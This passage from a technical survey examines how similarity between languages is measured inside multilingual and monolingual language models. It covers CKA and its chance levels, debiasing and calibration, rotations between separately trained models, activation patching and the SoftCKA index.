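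Yet Del and Fishel (2021), in *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs*, the revised version of their paper on [CLS] vectors, wrote that the study by Wu and colleagues "directly supports" the finding that early layers are less aligned than middle ones. In 2022, they cited it again, alongside the work of Muller and colleagues, as evidence that similarity grows with depth and drops only moderately near the end. Muller and colleagues, who borrowed only the index from the earlier study, did find this pattern, but the CKA results of Wu and colleagues don't show it.

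In other experiments, Wu and colleagues aligned separate encoders word by word. Transfer worked best from the middle layers, and word translation was better in higher layers than in lower ones, but sentence matching was best in the lower layers. The study therefore provides some evidence that transfer peaks in the middle layers, but no evidence that CKA does.

It is unclear why these encoders differ from mBERT and XLM-R. The similarity index and the pooling are the same, and Del and Fishel also used XNLI sentences when they found peaks at layer 8 of mBERT and layer 7 of XLM-R. Next-sentence prediction can't explain the difference, since XLM-R doesn't use it. The remaining candidates are the number of layers, the number of languages (two instead of about a hundred) and the amount of training. Wu and colleagues didn't vary any of these in their CKA measurements.

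A middle-layer peak in similarity also does not seem to require the languages to share a model. Vulić and colleagues found a peak at layers 5 to 8 in word-level measurements that included pairs of monolingual BERT models.

### Separate decoders in nine languages

In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues extended the comparison to decoders, which predict each token from the ones before it. They used Goldfish, a family of small models, each trained on a single language. The main experiments cover all 36 pairs of English, French, German, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. Each model has 12 layers of 768 units, 125 million parameters and its own vocabulary. Each was trained on about 1,000 megabytes of text, with the amount adjusted so that the text in each language conveys a similar amount of information.

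Supposedly monolingual collections often contain some English, which could spoil such a test. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran a language classifier on 5,000 lines from each collection. It confidently labelled at most 0.1% of the lines in the other eight languages as English, which corresponds to about one megabyte per model. The smallest collection on which they measured any similarity was five times that size.

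The next table gives last-layer CKA, averaged over the 36 pairs, for sentences from FLORES, which contains the same sentences in many languages. The position-weighted average gives later tokens more weight. The last row compares individual words with their translations.

| Unit of comparison | Translations | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence, mean pooling | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Sentence, position-weighted | 0.78 | 0.17 |
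| Word | 0.38 | 0.03 |

(The separate scores for the 36 pairs, listed in the appendix, average about 0.79 and 0.23 under mean pooling. The two sets of figures disagree on the level of similarity but give almost the same gap.)

The two models' representations of individual words are much less similar than their representations of whole sentences. Averaging evidently hides many differences between the models, so a high sentence-level CKA doesn't mean they represent each word the same way.

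The layer profile for English and French is nearly flat from layer 0 onward under all three methods. At layer 0, attention has not yet mixed information between the words of a sentence, and the two models share no vocabulary. Most of the similarity at that layer must come from which words the sentences contain. For example, two English sentences about elections use related words, and so do their French translations. CKA can therefore reach this level before a model has combined any words into a meaning.

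Zhou and colleagues also compared the English Goldfish model with Pythia-160M, another research group's English model with the same number of layers and units. Similarity was high at the input and output and lower in the middle, almost the reverse of mBERT's profile. A pair of Chinese models gave the same U shape. The models in each pair shared a language but differed in tokenizer, training set and training procedure, so a dip in the middle layers can come from differences unrelated to language.

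Average CKA between languages rose at each step as the training text grew from 5 to 10, 100 and 1,000 megabytes, while the shuffled scores stayed low. The models trained on 100 and 1,000 megabytes also had about three times as many parameters as the other two, but the rises from 5 to 10 and from 100 to 1,000 megabytes must come from the added text, because model size did not change in those steps.

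Related languages also had higher CKA scores. In the main results, English and German scored 0.82 and Chinese and Arabic 0.64, though the appendix shows a narrower range. Of the several distance measures Zhou and colleagues compared with CKA, differences in syntax were the strongest predictor, with a Spearman correlation of −0.64. The two models' prediction error on their own languages had a correlation of −0.43. Differences in sound systems did not correlate significantly with CKA, as one would expect of models that only read text.

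The significance levels are probably overstated, because the 36 pairs reuse nine languages and so are not independent. Translators may also follow the original more closely when the target language has similar syntax, which would make the sentences themselves more alike. Comparisons of English with Tagalog, Swahili, Uzbek and Amharic still scored 0.39 to 0.58 above the shuffled baseline, so the effect extends beyond languages with large amounts of text.

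Zhou and colleagues tested five models with between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, one each for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian, made by different groups. With position-weighted averages, the mean last-layer CKA across the ten language pairs was 0.71, compared with 0.18 after shuffling.

Two of the five are doubtful examples of monolingual models. Minerva, the Italian one, has about as much English as Italian in its training data, and Bielik, the Polish one, builds on Qwen2.5, a multilingual model. The result doesn't depend on these two models, since the three pairs that include neither of them average 0.74.

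### One rotation recovers most translations

CKA ignores rotations, so a high score between two models leaves open how to get from one set of vectors to the other. Zhou and colleagues looked for the map directly. They collected about 5,000 parallel sentences per language pair and used 80% of them to find the rotation W that brings the vectors X of one model closest to the vectors Y of the other:

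minimise ‖XW − Y‖² subject to WᵀW = I

The condition on W allows only rotations and reflections, which keep all lengths and angles. Finding W under this condition is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Its exact solution is W = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XᵀY.

They then mapped the remaining sentences and checked how often the nearest vector in the other language belonged to the translation. For comparison, they also fitted two other maps, a linear map plus a shift that could stretch the vectors freely and a neural network with one hidden layer. The scores below are averages for the last layer.

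| Map between the two models | Translations matched | Mean squared error | CKA after mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.258 | 0.713 |
| Rotation | 88.7% | 0.689 | 0.713 |
| Linear map with shift | 81.4% | 0.439 | 0.762 |
| Neural network | 80.9% | 0.456 | 0.760 |

The first two rows have the same CKA because rotating the vectors does not change it. Sentence matching is near chance with the vectors as the models produce them, but it succeeds almost nine times in ten after a single rotation. A CKA of 0.713 can therefore occur both when two languages look unrelated in a direct comparison and when they line up well. The quarter turn in the four-sentence example showed the same effect on a smaller scale.

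The rotation was chosen without using the test sentences, so its success is not an artefact of fitting. The two more flexible maps bring the vectors closer on average but match fewer translations. Zhou and colleagues suggest that stretching distorts the angles that matching relies on.

The rotation is far from exact, though. At layer 8, for English paired with French, Russian, Chinese or Arabic, the remaining error is 79% to 93% as large as the target vectors. Matching still works because the error is spread thinly over many directions, so it rarely pushes a vector towards any one wrong sentence. About 90% of the error lies outside the ten directions in which the target vectors vary most. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model may not use the directions that contain the error, but they didn't test this. A tagger that depends on a handful of directions shows that variance is a poor guide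 to whether a direction is used.

CKA also doesn't show where in the network the rotation works best. For English and French, CKA hardly changes across layers, but matching after a rotation peaks at layers 6 to 8 in most pairs. On a harder test that adds the training sentences to the candidates, matching after a rotation reaches 98.1% for English and French at layer 8, while the average over all pairs at the last layer is 77.5%. Wu and colleagues found a closer link in their encoders, where CKA and matching after a rotation had a correlation above 0.9 across layers for all four language pairs, though each correlation is based on only nine layers.

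Wu and colleagues tested whether vectors that match after a rotation are also useful for parsing and NER. They froze the lower layers of the English encoder and trained new layers on top using English examples. To test on Chinese, for example, they ran a Chinese sentence through the lower layers of the Chinese encoder, rotated its word vectors into the English encoder's space, and passed them to the new layers. They learned the rotation from pairs of corresponding words in 10,000 parallel sentences. Transfer was reasonably good, but worse than with a bilingual encoder in every case except parsing from English to French. The shortfall was larger in NER than in parsing.

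*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) shows that a classifier can move between monolingual models without any rotation. The classifier was trained on Amazon reviews using the output of one monolingual RoBERTa model (a relative of BERT), then applied to the output of another. Its accuracy was close to guessing with the original vectors, but well above that when each review was represented by its similarities to a fixed set of reference sentences, which were translated for the other language. CKA compares the same kind of information: how much each text resembles other texts in its own language. The classifier could use this information only because the references in the two languages were translations of each other.

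### Moving a fact from one model to another

The strictest test in the Goldfish study changes what a model predicts. Zhou and colleagues gave the German model a prompt such as "Die Hauptstadt von Frankreich ist" ("The capital of France is") and gave the English model the equivalent English prompt about another country, such as Japan. At every layer from a chosen one to the last, they replaced the German model's hidden state for "Frankreich" with the English model's rotated hidden state for "Japan". The German model then completed its prompt. If the rotation preserves the identity of the country, Tokyo should become a more likely answer.

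Researchers also use this method, called activation patching, inside multilingual models. The experiment here used 30 countries, which gave 870 combinations for each of five target languages (French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese). Zhou and colleagues had fitted the rotation to whole sentences, and it was not adjusted for single words or for this task.

Inserting rotated hidden states from the English model made the inserted country's capital more likely in 66% to 85% of cases, depending on the language. Inserting states from the target model itself, which sets a ceiling, did so in 76% to 98% of cases. Two controls did not transfer the country. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the English model's hidden states made the capital more likely in about 50% of cases, and English states without the rotation did so in less than 50%.

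A capital counts as a success if its probability rises at all, even if Paris is still the model's first choice, so Zhou and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as flipping the prediction. They also chose the starting layer separately for each language to give good results. When they fixed it at layer 2 in a further experiment, the success rate for German was 79.7% instead of 85%.

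The controls do not rule out one simpler explanation. A rotated vector might encode only that the word is some country other than France, which would raise the German model's probability for many capitals, including Tokyo. One test would be to insert the rotated vector for a third country and check whether the probability of Tokyo still rises.

The experiment with a fixed layer covered six other kinds of fact between English and German, such as which country a city is in and who wrote a work. Rotated vectors did better than random ones on all seven kinds, and clearly better on the four with the most examples. For a country's continent, the success rate was 53.3% with rotated vectors and 5.3% with random ones. The chance level therefore isn't always 50%, so the margin over random vectors is a fairer measure than the success rate alone.

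Separately trained models can also arrive at similar procedures. In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared English-only GPT-2 small with a Chinese-only model of the same architecture. Both models had to complete a sentence about two people with the right name, as in "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The researchers traced which attention heads each model relied on and found largely the same sequence of steps. But some heads had no counterpart, such as a type found only in the English model that lowers the score of the correct name.

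### What a high CKA says about sharing

Separate models might develop similar patterns because people write about the same world in every language, an idea known as the Platonic representation hypothesis. Languages may also share deeper structure. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) explores that possibility with artificial languages that share higher-level grammar rules but differ in lower-level ones. It also cites evidence that CKA gives only limited support for the Platonic hypothesis, while measures based on nearest neighbours support it better. By that standard, the sentence matching after rotation in the Goldfish study is stronger evidence of convergence than its CKA scores.

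A high CKA between two languages in a multilingual model means that the model arranges the same sentences in similar patterns in both. It doesn't establish that shared weights produced the similarity, because separate monolingual models reach similar scores. A shuffled baseline can't establish this either, since it tests only whether the score depends on the translation pairing. Measuring what sharing adds requires monolingual models of the same design trained on the same text. Wu and colleagues had such models and found that sharing added little to CKA.

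Joint training does add a common orientation. In mBERT, Pires and colleagues matched more than half of the translations at most layers by correcting only for the language offset, without any rotation. The Goldfish models, used as they are, match 0.2% of translations. The two tests differ in their sentences and in the correction for the offset, but those differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

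Wu and colleagues suggest that the common orientation might arise because model capacity is limited. If different languages tend to produce similar patterns, a model can use less capacity by aligning those patterns and processing them with the same weights. Their results fit this explanation, but they didn't test it by limiting capacity.

CKA alone reveals little about whether two languages share processing, as an artificial case shows. Suppose we join an English-only and a French-only model into one network with 1,536 units per layer, where English sentences activate only the first 768 units and French sentences only the other 768. The added zeros don't change the dot product between any two sentences in the same language, so CKA between the languages is the same as it was between the separate models, perhaps 0.7, even though the languages share no active units. A classifier trained on the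 English half would receive only zeros from a French sentence. Multilingual BERT can't work like this, because its classifiers transfer between languages and its sentences can be matched across languages without a rotation, but its CKA scores alone would not rule it out.

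## Chance levels, sample size and dominant dimensions

Linear CKA gives even unrelated sets of vectors a score above 0. With 1,000 sentences and 768 units, unrelated data can average as much as 0.43, more than half of the 0.78 that Muller and colleagues measured between English and Russian. A single direction with very large variance can also push CKA close to 1 or 0, almost regardless of what the rest of the vectors contain. Both effects can change the pattern of CKA scores across layers as well as their overall level.

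### The expected score for unrelated sentences

Suppose X and Y are n × d matrices of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, where n is the number of sentences and d the number of units. Each entry of YᵀX is a sum of n independent products with mean 0 and variance 1, so its expected square is n. YᵀX has d² entries, so the numerator of CKA, which is the sum of their squares, is about nd².

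In the denominator, each of the d diagonal entries of XᵀX is a sum of n squares, close to n, and together they add dn² to the squared norm. The remaining entries, roughly d² of them, add about n each. The same goes for YᵀY, so the whole denominator is about dn² + nd², and

CKA ≈ nd² / (dn² + nd²) = d / (n + d)

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote a more general approximation for matrices of different widths, which reduces to d/(n + d + 1) when the widths are equal. They also compared a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns. CKA rose with the number of columns, from about 0.07 to 0.71 by their formula, even though the matrices were unrelated.

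Real sentence vectors vary much more in some directions than in others. The usual way to allow for this is to replace d with an effective dimension, the participation ratio of the eigenvalues λ:

PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

The effective dimension equals d if every direction has the same variance, and 1 if all the variance is in a single direction. The table gives the chance level for three values of the effective dimension.

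| Sentences | 768 | 300 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.002 |

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average CKA over all possible shuffles is exactly √(PR_X · PR_Y)/(n − 1), where PR_X and PR_Y are the participation ratios computed from the sample. This agrees with d/(n + d) because a small sample understates the effective dimension. Multiplying a published shuffled score by n − 1 therefore gives a rough estimate of the layer's effective dimension.

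CCA has a higher chance level than CKA because it rescales every direction to equal variance. This raises the participation ratio to its maximum of 768, so the chance level of mean-squared CCA on 1,000 sentences is 768/999, or 0.77.

### How chance can bend a layer profile

If sample size added the same amount at every layer, the profile would keep its shape. But the effective dimension can differ between layers. When two languages have the same effective dimension, the reasoning above extends to data that really are related. With b for the chance level and s for the CKA that an unlimited supply of sentences would give,

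measured CKA ≈ b + (1 − b)s

Suppose s is 0.5 at every layer of a model, while the effective dimension is 20 near the input, 300 in the middle and 20 near the output. With 1,000 sentences, the measured values are about 0.51, 0.62 and 0.51. The peak in the middle comes from the higher effective dimension, not from greater similarity between the languages. With 10,000 sentences, the middle value drops to 0.51 and the peak almost disappears.

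The formula also limits how much of the English–Russian result could be chance. Even if all 768 dimensions of mBERT varied equally at layer 5, a measured 0.78 would correspond to an s of about 0.61. Most of the similarity at the peak is therefore real, but the peak's position is less certain. Muller and colleagues found it at layer 5 with 1,000 sentences, while Del and Fishel found it around layer 8 with 10,000, where chance can add at most 0.07. A difference in effective dimension between layers 5 and 8 might explain some of this discrepancy. Recalculating Del and Fishel's profile on random subsets of 1,000 sentences would test this, since the text and the model would stay the same.

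The problem is severe with very small samples. Huang and colleagues used 100 sentences per language, so the chance level for a layer of 4,096 units could be as high as 0.98. The real figure is surely lower, but differences in effective dimension between languages could easily have obscured differences in similarity. This may be part of why CKA predicted performance so poorly in their study.

### Debiased CKA

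In the pairwise form of CKA, the chance level comes from the diagonals of XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which hold the squared length of each sentence vector. Shuffling the sentences pairs up different squared lengths, but these are never negative, so their products still add up to a positive number.

Debiased CKA leaves the diagonal out. It sets the diagonal of each table K to zero, then centres the other entries with slightly altered divisors. If rᵢ is the sum of row i and t is the sum of the whole table,

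K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − rᵢ/(n − 2) − rⱼ/(n − 2) + t/((n − 1)(n − 2)) for i ≠ j

The score is again the cosine between the two tables, but it can now be negative, and its average over all shuffles is exactly zero. Shi and colleagues also derive the spread around zero, which depends only on the number of sentences. The typical size of a shuffled score is about 0.0014 for 1,000 sentences and 0.014 for 100.

Murphy and colleagues show that debiasing CKA can change a conclusion about layers. They compared two image-recognition networks with brain scans of people looking at the same 720 pictures. Ordinary CKA rose over the layers of both networks, but it rose in much the same way when they shuffled the brain data. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data. Only debiased CKA showed the pattern found in other research, with early visual areas matching the lower layers best and later areas matching the upper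 layers best.

They suggest that ordinary CKA partly reflects a general pattern found in all brain responses to pictures. Shi and colleagues' formula allows a simpler explanation, because the expected shuffled score depends only on the two effective dimensions and the number of pictures.

Debiased CKA is still biased downward when researchers record only some of a system's units, as they must in a brain. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this bias. If both systems have effective dimension γ and researchers record Q units from each, debiased CKA is about 1/(1 + (γ − 1)/Q) times its true value. Two perfectly matched systems with γ = 300 score 0.40 when Q is 200. In a language model, researchers can record every unit of a layer (768 in mBERT), so they need to correct for this bias only if they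 deliberately select a subset.

### One large dimension

Neither a bigger sample nor debiasing helps when one direction has most of the variance. In the earlier example of two languages that agree only on their long axis, CKA was 0.9999. The units in that example are multiples of three uncorrelated patterns over the four sentences:

a = (1, 1, −1, −1), b = (1, −1, 1, −1), c = (1, −1, −1, 1)

English uses 10a and b, and French uses 10a and c, so they share only a, with or without the factor of 10. Without that factor, ‖YᵀX‖² would be 4² = 16, the two norms in the denominator would multiply to 32, and CKA would be 0.5.

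| Units in English and French | CKA | Average over shuffles | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and a, c | 0.50 | 0.67 | −0.50 |
| 10a, b and 10a, c | 0.9999 | 0.34 | 0.9998 |

The small sample explains why sharing half of the dimensions gives a score below chance in the first row. Enlarging the shared unit raises the score and lowers the chance level, because it reduces the effective dimension from 2 to about 1. A comparison with shuffled data would therefore make the second result look especially convincing. It is convincing evidence that the languages agree on a, but it doesn't show whether they agree on b and c.

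If the languages instead differ along the dominant direction, CKA falls towards zero however similar they are in other directions. Del and Fishel suspect that this explains the NormFormer result.

### Changing CKA without changing what a network does

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how far someone can lower CKA by moving some of the data points. Take a set of vectors X and make a copy in which a fraction p of the points stay where they are and the others all move the same distance in the same direction. As the distance grows, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

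p/(1 − p) · ‖m‖²/E‖x‖² · √PR

where m is the average of the points that stayed, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the points, and p is at most one half (the result also holds for larger fractions). The move creates a new dominant direction in the copy, one that records only which group a point belongs to. CKA then measures how much of that grouping was already present in the original.

In a set of 10,000 sentences with an effective dimension of 100, moving a single average point far enough lowers CKA to about 0.001. The distance has to be very large, however, as Davari and colleagues saw in their test on an image network.

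A much smaller shift was enough to lower CKA when a whole class of images was moved. The researchers took the vectors of 10,000 images from the last layer before the output and moved one class in a direction that kept it on the correct side of every boundary between classes. CKA with the original vectors soon fell to nearly zero, yet the same linear classifier still labelled more than 90% of both sets correctly. Such a shift also has no effect on the output of later layers if their weights are at right angles to its direction.

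Davari and colleagues then retrained the network to produce a CKA map they chose, while preserving its outputs. A CKA map is the grid of CKA scores between every pair of layers. The original network classified 85.9% of test images correctly.

| Target for the CKA map | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4% |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% |
| All layers as different as possible | 85.4% |

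They also produced CKA maps that look like a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. In the network retrained to make all its layers similar, they found that part of one class had moved far away from everything else. This is the manipulation described by their theorem, although the training objective did not specify it.

These networks were trained to produce misleading CKA values, and Davari and colleagues say that some of the changes may not occur in many applications. Their results don't show that pretraining has a similar effect on mBERT, but they do show that a network's behaviour can't be inferred from its CKA profile, or its CKA profile from its behaviour. In a cross-lingual comparison, the natural counterpart would be a group of sentences, such as questions or very short inputs, whose representations lie far from the rest in one language but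 not in the other.

### Outlier units in mBERT and XLM-R

Both encoders have units with unusually large values, although researchers disagree about mBERT. Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, mean-pooled sentences in many languages and looked for units whose average lay more than three standard deviations from that of the other units. They also calculated how much each one contributes to the cosine similarity between two random sentences. At layer 8 they found:

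| Model | Average cosine | Unit | Average value | Contribution to the cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 0.92 | 588 | −15.18 | 0.77 |
| mBERT (cased) | 0.73 | 227 | −11.64 | 0.39 |
| mBERT (cased) | 0.73 | 195 | −8.01 | 0.16 |

In the last layer of XLM-R, unit 588 contributes 0.89 of an average cosine similarity of 0.99, while no unit in the last layer of mBERT contributes more than 0.03.

Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space*, found no major outliers in mBERT. The largest contribution of any unit was 0.041, compared with 0.385 in English BERT. But they examined single words in the last layer of the uncased model, while Hämmerl and colleagues used sentence averages from the cased one. The two studies largely agree on the last layer, where both found only small contributions. The large outliers in mBERT are at layer 8, which Rajaee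 and Pilehvar did not examine.

The measurements don't establish that unit 588 dominates CKA in XLM-R, because they concern the unit's average value, which CKA subtracts. CKA depends on how much the unit varies from one sentence to the next, and neither study reports this. Units with large averages may well have large variances too.

The effect of dominant dimensions is easy to check. A layer's participation ratio can be computed from sentences in only one language, and recomputing the CKA profile without the largest principal component would show how much the profile depends on it. The closest published evidence comes from Holmström and colleagues, who found that one or two components account for nearly all the variance among token vectors in about half of the decoders they studied.

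### The 2026 dispute over calibration

In 2026, researchers disputed the effect of chance on CKA in studies of whether larger vision and language models come to represent the world in the same way. In February, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argued in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that model width and depth had inflated the evidence that they do. Wider models have more dimensions, which raises the chance level of CKA. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report only the highest score, which tends to rise with the number of pairs compared.

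Their remedy works for any index. They shuffle the pairing 200 times, take the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed, and rescale the observed score:

calibrated score = (observed − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative

This calculation inverts the earlier formula for measured CKA, with τ in place of b. When the reported number is a maximum over layers, the maximum is recomputed for every shuffle.

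Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. CKA's correlation with the language model's ability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for an index that counts how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. They concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other but not on the overall arrangement.

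In October, Shi and colleagues replied that the calibration could have removed the trend. Neighbour overlap has the same chance level at every layer, k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n samples, but the chance level of CKA depends on effective dimension. The layers with the highest effective dimension therefore set the threshold for the whole model, even if the best match occurs at a different layer. If that threshold grows faster with model size than the best score does, calibration can reverse a trend.

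They measured the trend as the rank correlation between CKA and the size of the language model, within four model families.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, either halfway up or at the top, the trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. Their explanation is incomplete, because calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, to −0.88, contrary to their prediction. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant.

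Preprocessing mattered as much as calibration. At mid depth in BLOOMZ, the CKA trend was 0.70 when Shi and colleagues clipped extreme values before scaling each vector to unit length, and −1.00 when they only scaled the vectors. A few very large activations can evidently change the sign of the trend.

A layer profile between languages mostly avoids the problem of taking the maximum over many layer pairs, because it compares each layer only with the same layer in the other language. The chance level still varies from layer to layer, which is a reason to calibrate each layer against its own shuffled baseline, or to use debiased CKA, rather than apply one threshold to the whole curve.

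### Which profiles have a control

Few of the published measurements on mBERT and XLM-R include such a control. The chance levels in the table assume that all 768 dimensions vary equally, which gives the highest possible values.

| Study | Sample for mBERT | Highest chance level | Control for CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muller and colleagues | 1,000 sentences | 0.43 | None |
| Del and Fishel (2021) | 10,000 sentences | 0.07 | None |
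| Vulić and colleagues | 7,000 words | 0.10 | Randomly matched words |
| Rahamim and Belinkov | Batches of 8 sentences | 0.99 | Ten other batches |

The last study is sound despite its tiny batches, because it only compares the translation's score with those of other batches of the same size. Del and Fishel's 2021 profile of XLM-R has no control for CKA either, but they did scramble the pairs as a control for cosine similarity. In the first five layers, the [CLS] vectors of random pairs had a cosine close to 1, as did those of translations. Wu and colleagues studied their own bilingual and monolingual models and used an untrained encoder as the control.

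The missing control matters little for Del and Fishel's profiles, since chance could raise the curve by only a few hundredths, but it matters more for Muller and colleagues' profile.

### What shuffling removes besides meaning

A sentence and its translation have much in common besides meaning. Long sentences usually have long translations, and names, digits and punctuation often stay the same. Shuffling the pairs breaks these matches as well as the match in meaning.

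Sentence length alone can produce a large gap between CKA on translations and CKA on shuffled sentences. Suppose a layer encoded only sentence length. CKA with a single dimension is the square of the ordinary correlation, so if the lengths of translations had a correlation of 0.95, CKA would be 0.90. After shuffling 1,000 sentences, it would average 0.001. Debiased CKA and the calibrated score would also be close to 0.90, because both define chance by the same kind of shuffling.

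The gap between matched and shuffled scores cannot come from the shared architecture or from any statistic of a language's text as a whole, because shuffling changes neither. It could still come from surface properties that vary from sentence to sentence and survive translation. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* is therefore right to rule out the architecture, but goes too far in ruling out "surface token statistics" altogether.

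A stricter control would shuffle only among sentences with the same length, topic, and number of names and digits, so that these properties could not explain any remaining gap. Gröger and colleagues similarly require permutations in their method to preserve the grouping when samples fall into groups. Another option is to use regression to remove the part of each similarity table that is predictable from resemblance between the inputs. The untrained encoder that Wu and colleagues used is a weaker control, because it may register length or digits less clearly than a trained one.

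The harder test by Rahamim and Belinkov comes closest to a strict control on mBERT, because they chose wrong sentences with similar vectors, which were probably often similar in length or subject too. CKA on mean-pooled vectors still identified translations better at layer 5 than at layer 1 or layer 12, so a modest rise and fall remains under a control much stricter than random shuffling. However, they chose the wrong sentences afresh at each layer, so these may have been harder to reject at some layers than at others.

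## Larger encoders, decoder models and hybrid attention

Multilingual BERT dates from 2018 and is very small by current standards. Researchers have since found a similar rise and fall in similarity between languages across the layers of decoders and of encoders about 60 times its size. But most of this evidence comes from indexes other than linear CKA, and some of them measure something quite different from what CKA does.

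### Neuron-wise correlation from 270 million to 10.7 billion parameters

Del and Fishel calculated ANC, which correlates each unit with itself across two languages, at every layer of nine models. Four are versions of XLM-R: Base (270 million parameters), Large (550 million), XL (3.5 billion) and XXL (10.7 billion). The other five are XGLM decoders with 564 million to 7.5 billion parameters. Four of these decoders cover 30 languages, and the 4.5-billion-parameter version covers 134.

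The scores are averages over English paired with French, German, Russian and Estonian. In all nine models, ANC rises through the lower layers and falls towards the output. The XLM-R results suggest that the pattern survives a 40-fold increase in size, from 12 layers to 48. The XGLM results suggest that it doesn't depend on training with masked words either. (Del and Fishel put XXL at 85 times the size of mBERT, but the parameter counts give about 60.)

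These results use ANC rather than CKA, and the two indexes can differ widely. In the NormFormer encoder, ANC rises and falls as usual, while CKA drops to zero halfway through the layers. Del and Fishel's earlier CKA profiles cover no model larger than XLM-R Large. Holmström and colleagues calculated linear CKA for XGLM but published only averages over all layers, which can't show whether similarity rises or falls from layer to layer. The average for the 4.5-billion-parameter model, which has 48 layers, is 0.66.

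Del and Fishel conclude that all these models rely on the mechanism that Muller and colleagues described in mBERT. That goes further than their data, because they didn't repeat the reset experiment on the larger models.

Nobody seems to have published a cross-lingual layer profile for mmBERT or EuroBERT, two newer multilingual encoders, although *mmBERT* (2025) gives benchmark scores for both.

### Decoders under other measures

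Holmström and colleagues published layer profiles of decoders for two other measures. One is ILO, the index based on the languages of neighbouring tokens. For the other, they reduce the token vectors to the principal components that account for 98% of the variance, fit a Gaussian to each language's tokens, and count the tokens that fit another language's Gaussian better than that of their own language. In Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the BLOOM models with at least a billion parameters, both measures rise through the middle layers and fall towards the output.

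The second measure is easy to misread, because these are the ten models in which one or two components account for nearly all the variance. In the layers where the measure is high, a classifier that sees only the main components can no longer identify the language better than chance, but one that sees only the remaining components is right 96% to 99% of the time. In XGLM-4.5B, which has no dominant components, the measure peaks at 0.03, although ILO and ANC both indicate a good deal of sharing.

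Model size alone does not determine the second measure, which peaks at 0.21 in BLOOM-560M, 0.79 in BLOOM-7.1B and 0.92 in Qwen3-0.6B. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised it from 0.21 to 0.84 in BLOOM-560M. In BLOOM-1.1B, it rose from 0.13 to 0.79 between training steps 10,000 and 100,000. The profile of a single finished model may therefore depend on its training data and length of training as well as its architecture.

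The tokenizer also affects the profile. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 16-layer decoders with a billion parameters on English and one other language (German, French, Arabic or Chinese). They kept the vocabulary at 64,000 tokens but built it from text in 419, 20, 5 or 2 languages. A vocabulary spread over 419 languages has few entries for each, so it splits their words into more pieces.

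Sentence matching, measured with MEXA, improved up to the later layers and dropped only at the last one, so these models have a late plateau instead of a peak in the middle. For English and German, the first layer to match at least 90% of sentences was layer 13 with the 419-language vocabulary, layer 12 with 20 languages, layer 11 with five and layer 10 with two. Some of this shift may come from the amount of text, because every model trained on the same number of tokens, and a tokenizer that splits words finely fits less text into that number.

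Earlier matching brought no clear benefit. von Rad and colleagues compared each bilingual model with a model trained on the same amount of text in the target language alone. The choice of tokenizer changed the gain or loss from adding the second language by less than half a percentage point. This kind of transfer differs from fine-tuning in English and testing in French, but here too a large change in similarity between languages came with almost no change in transfer.

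### SoftCKA compares tokens directly

The most detailed profiles of recent decoders use an index called SoftCKA. Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed it in *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* to avoid averaging a sentence's tokens into one vector. Despite its name, SoftCKA also differs from linear CKA in other ways.

Take an English sentence with T₁ tokens and its French translation with T₂ tokens. The calculation has four steps.

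1. Compare every English token vector xᵢ with every French token vector yⱼ, using a Gaussian function of the distance between them. This gives a table K₁₂ with T₁ rows and T₂ columns:

   K₁₂[i, j] = exp(−‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

   An entry is 1 if the two vectors are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. Make a table K₁₁ of English tokens against English tokens and a table K₂₂ of French against French in the same way, with the same σ.
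2. Centre each table by subtracting its row means and column means and adding back the overall mean.
3. Square the entries of each centred table and add them up, which gives h₁₂, h₁₁ and h₂₂.
4. Add up each of these quantities over all the sentence pairs, then divide:

   SoftCKA = Σh₁₂ / √(Σh₁₁ · Σh₂₂)

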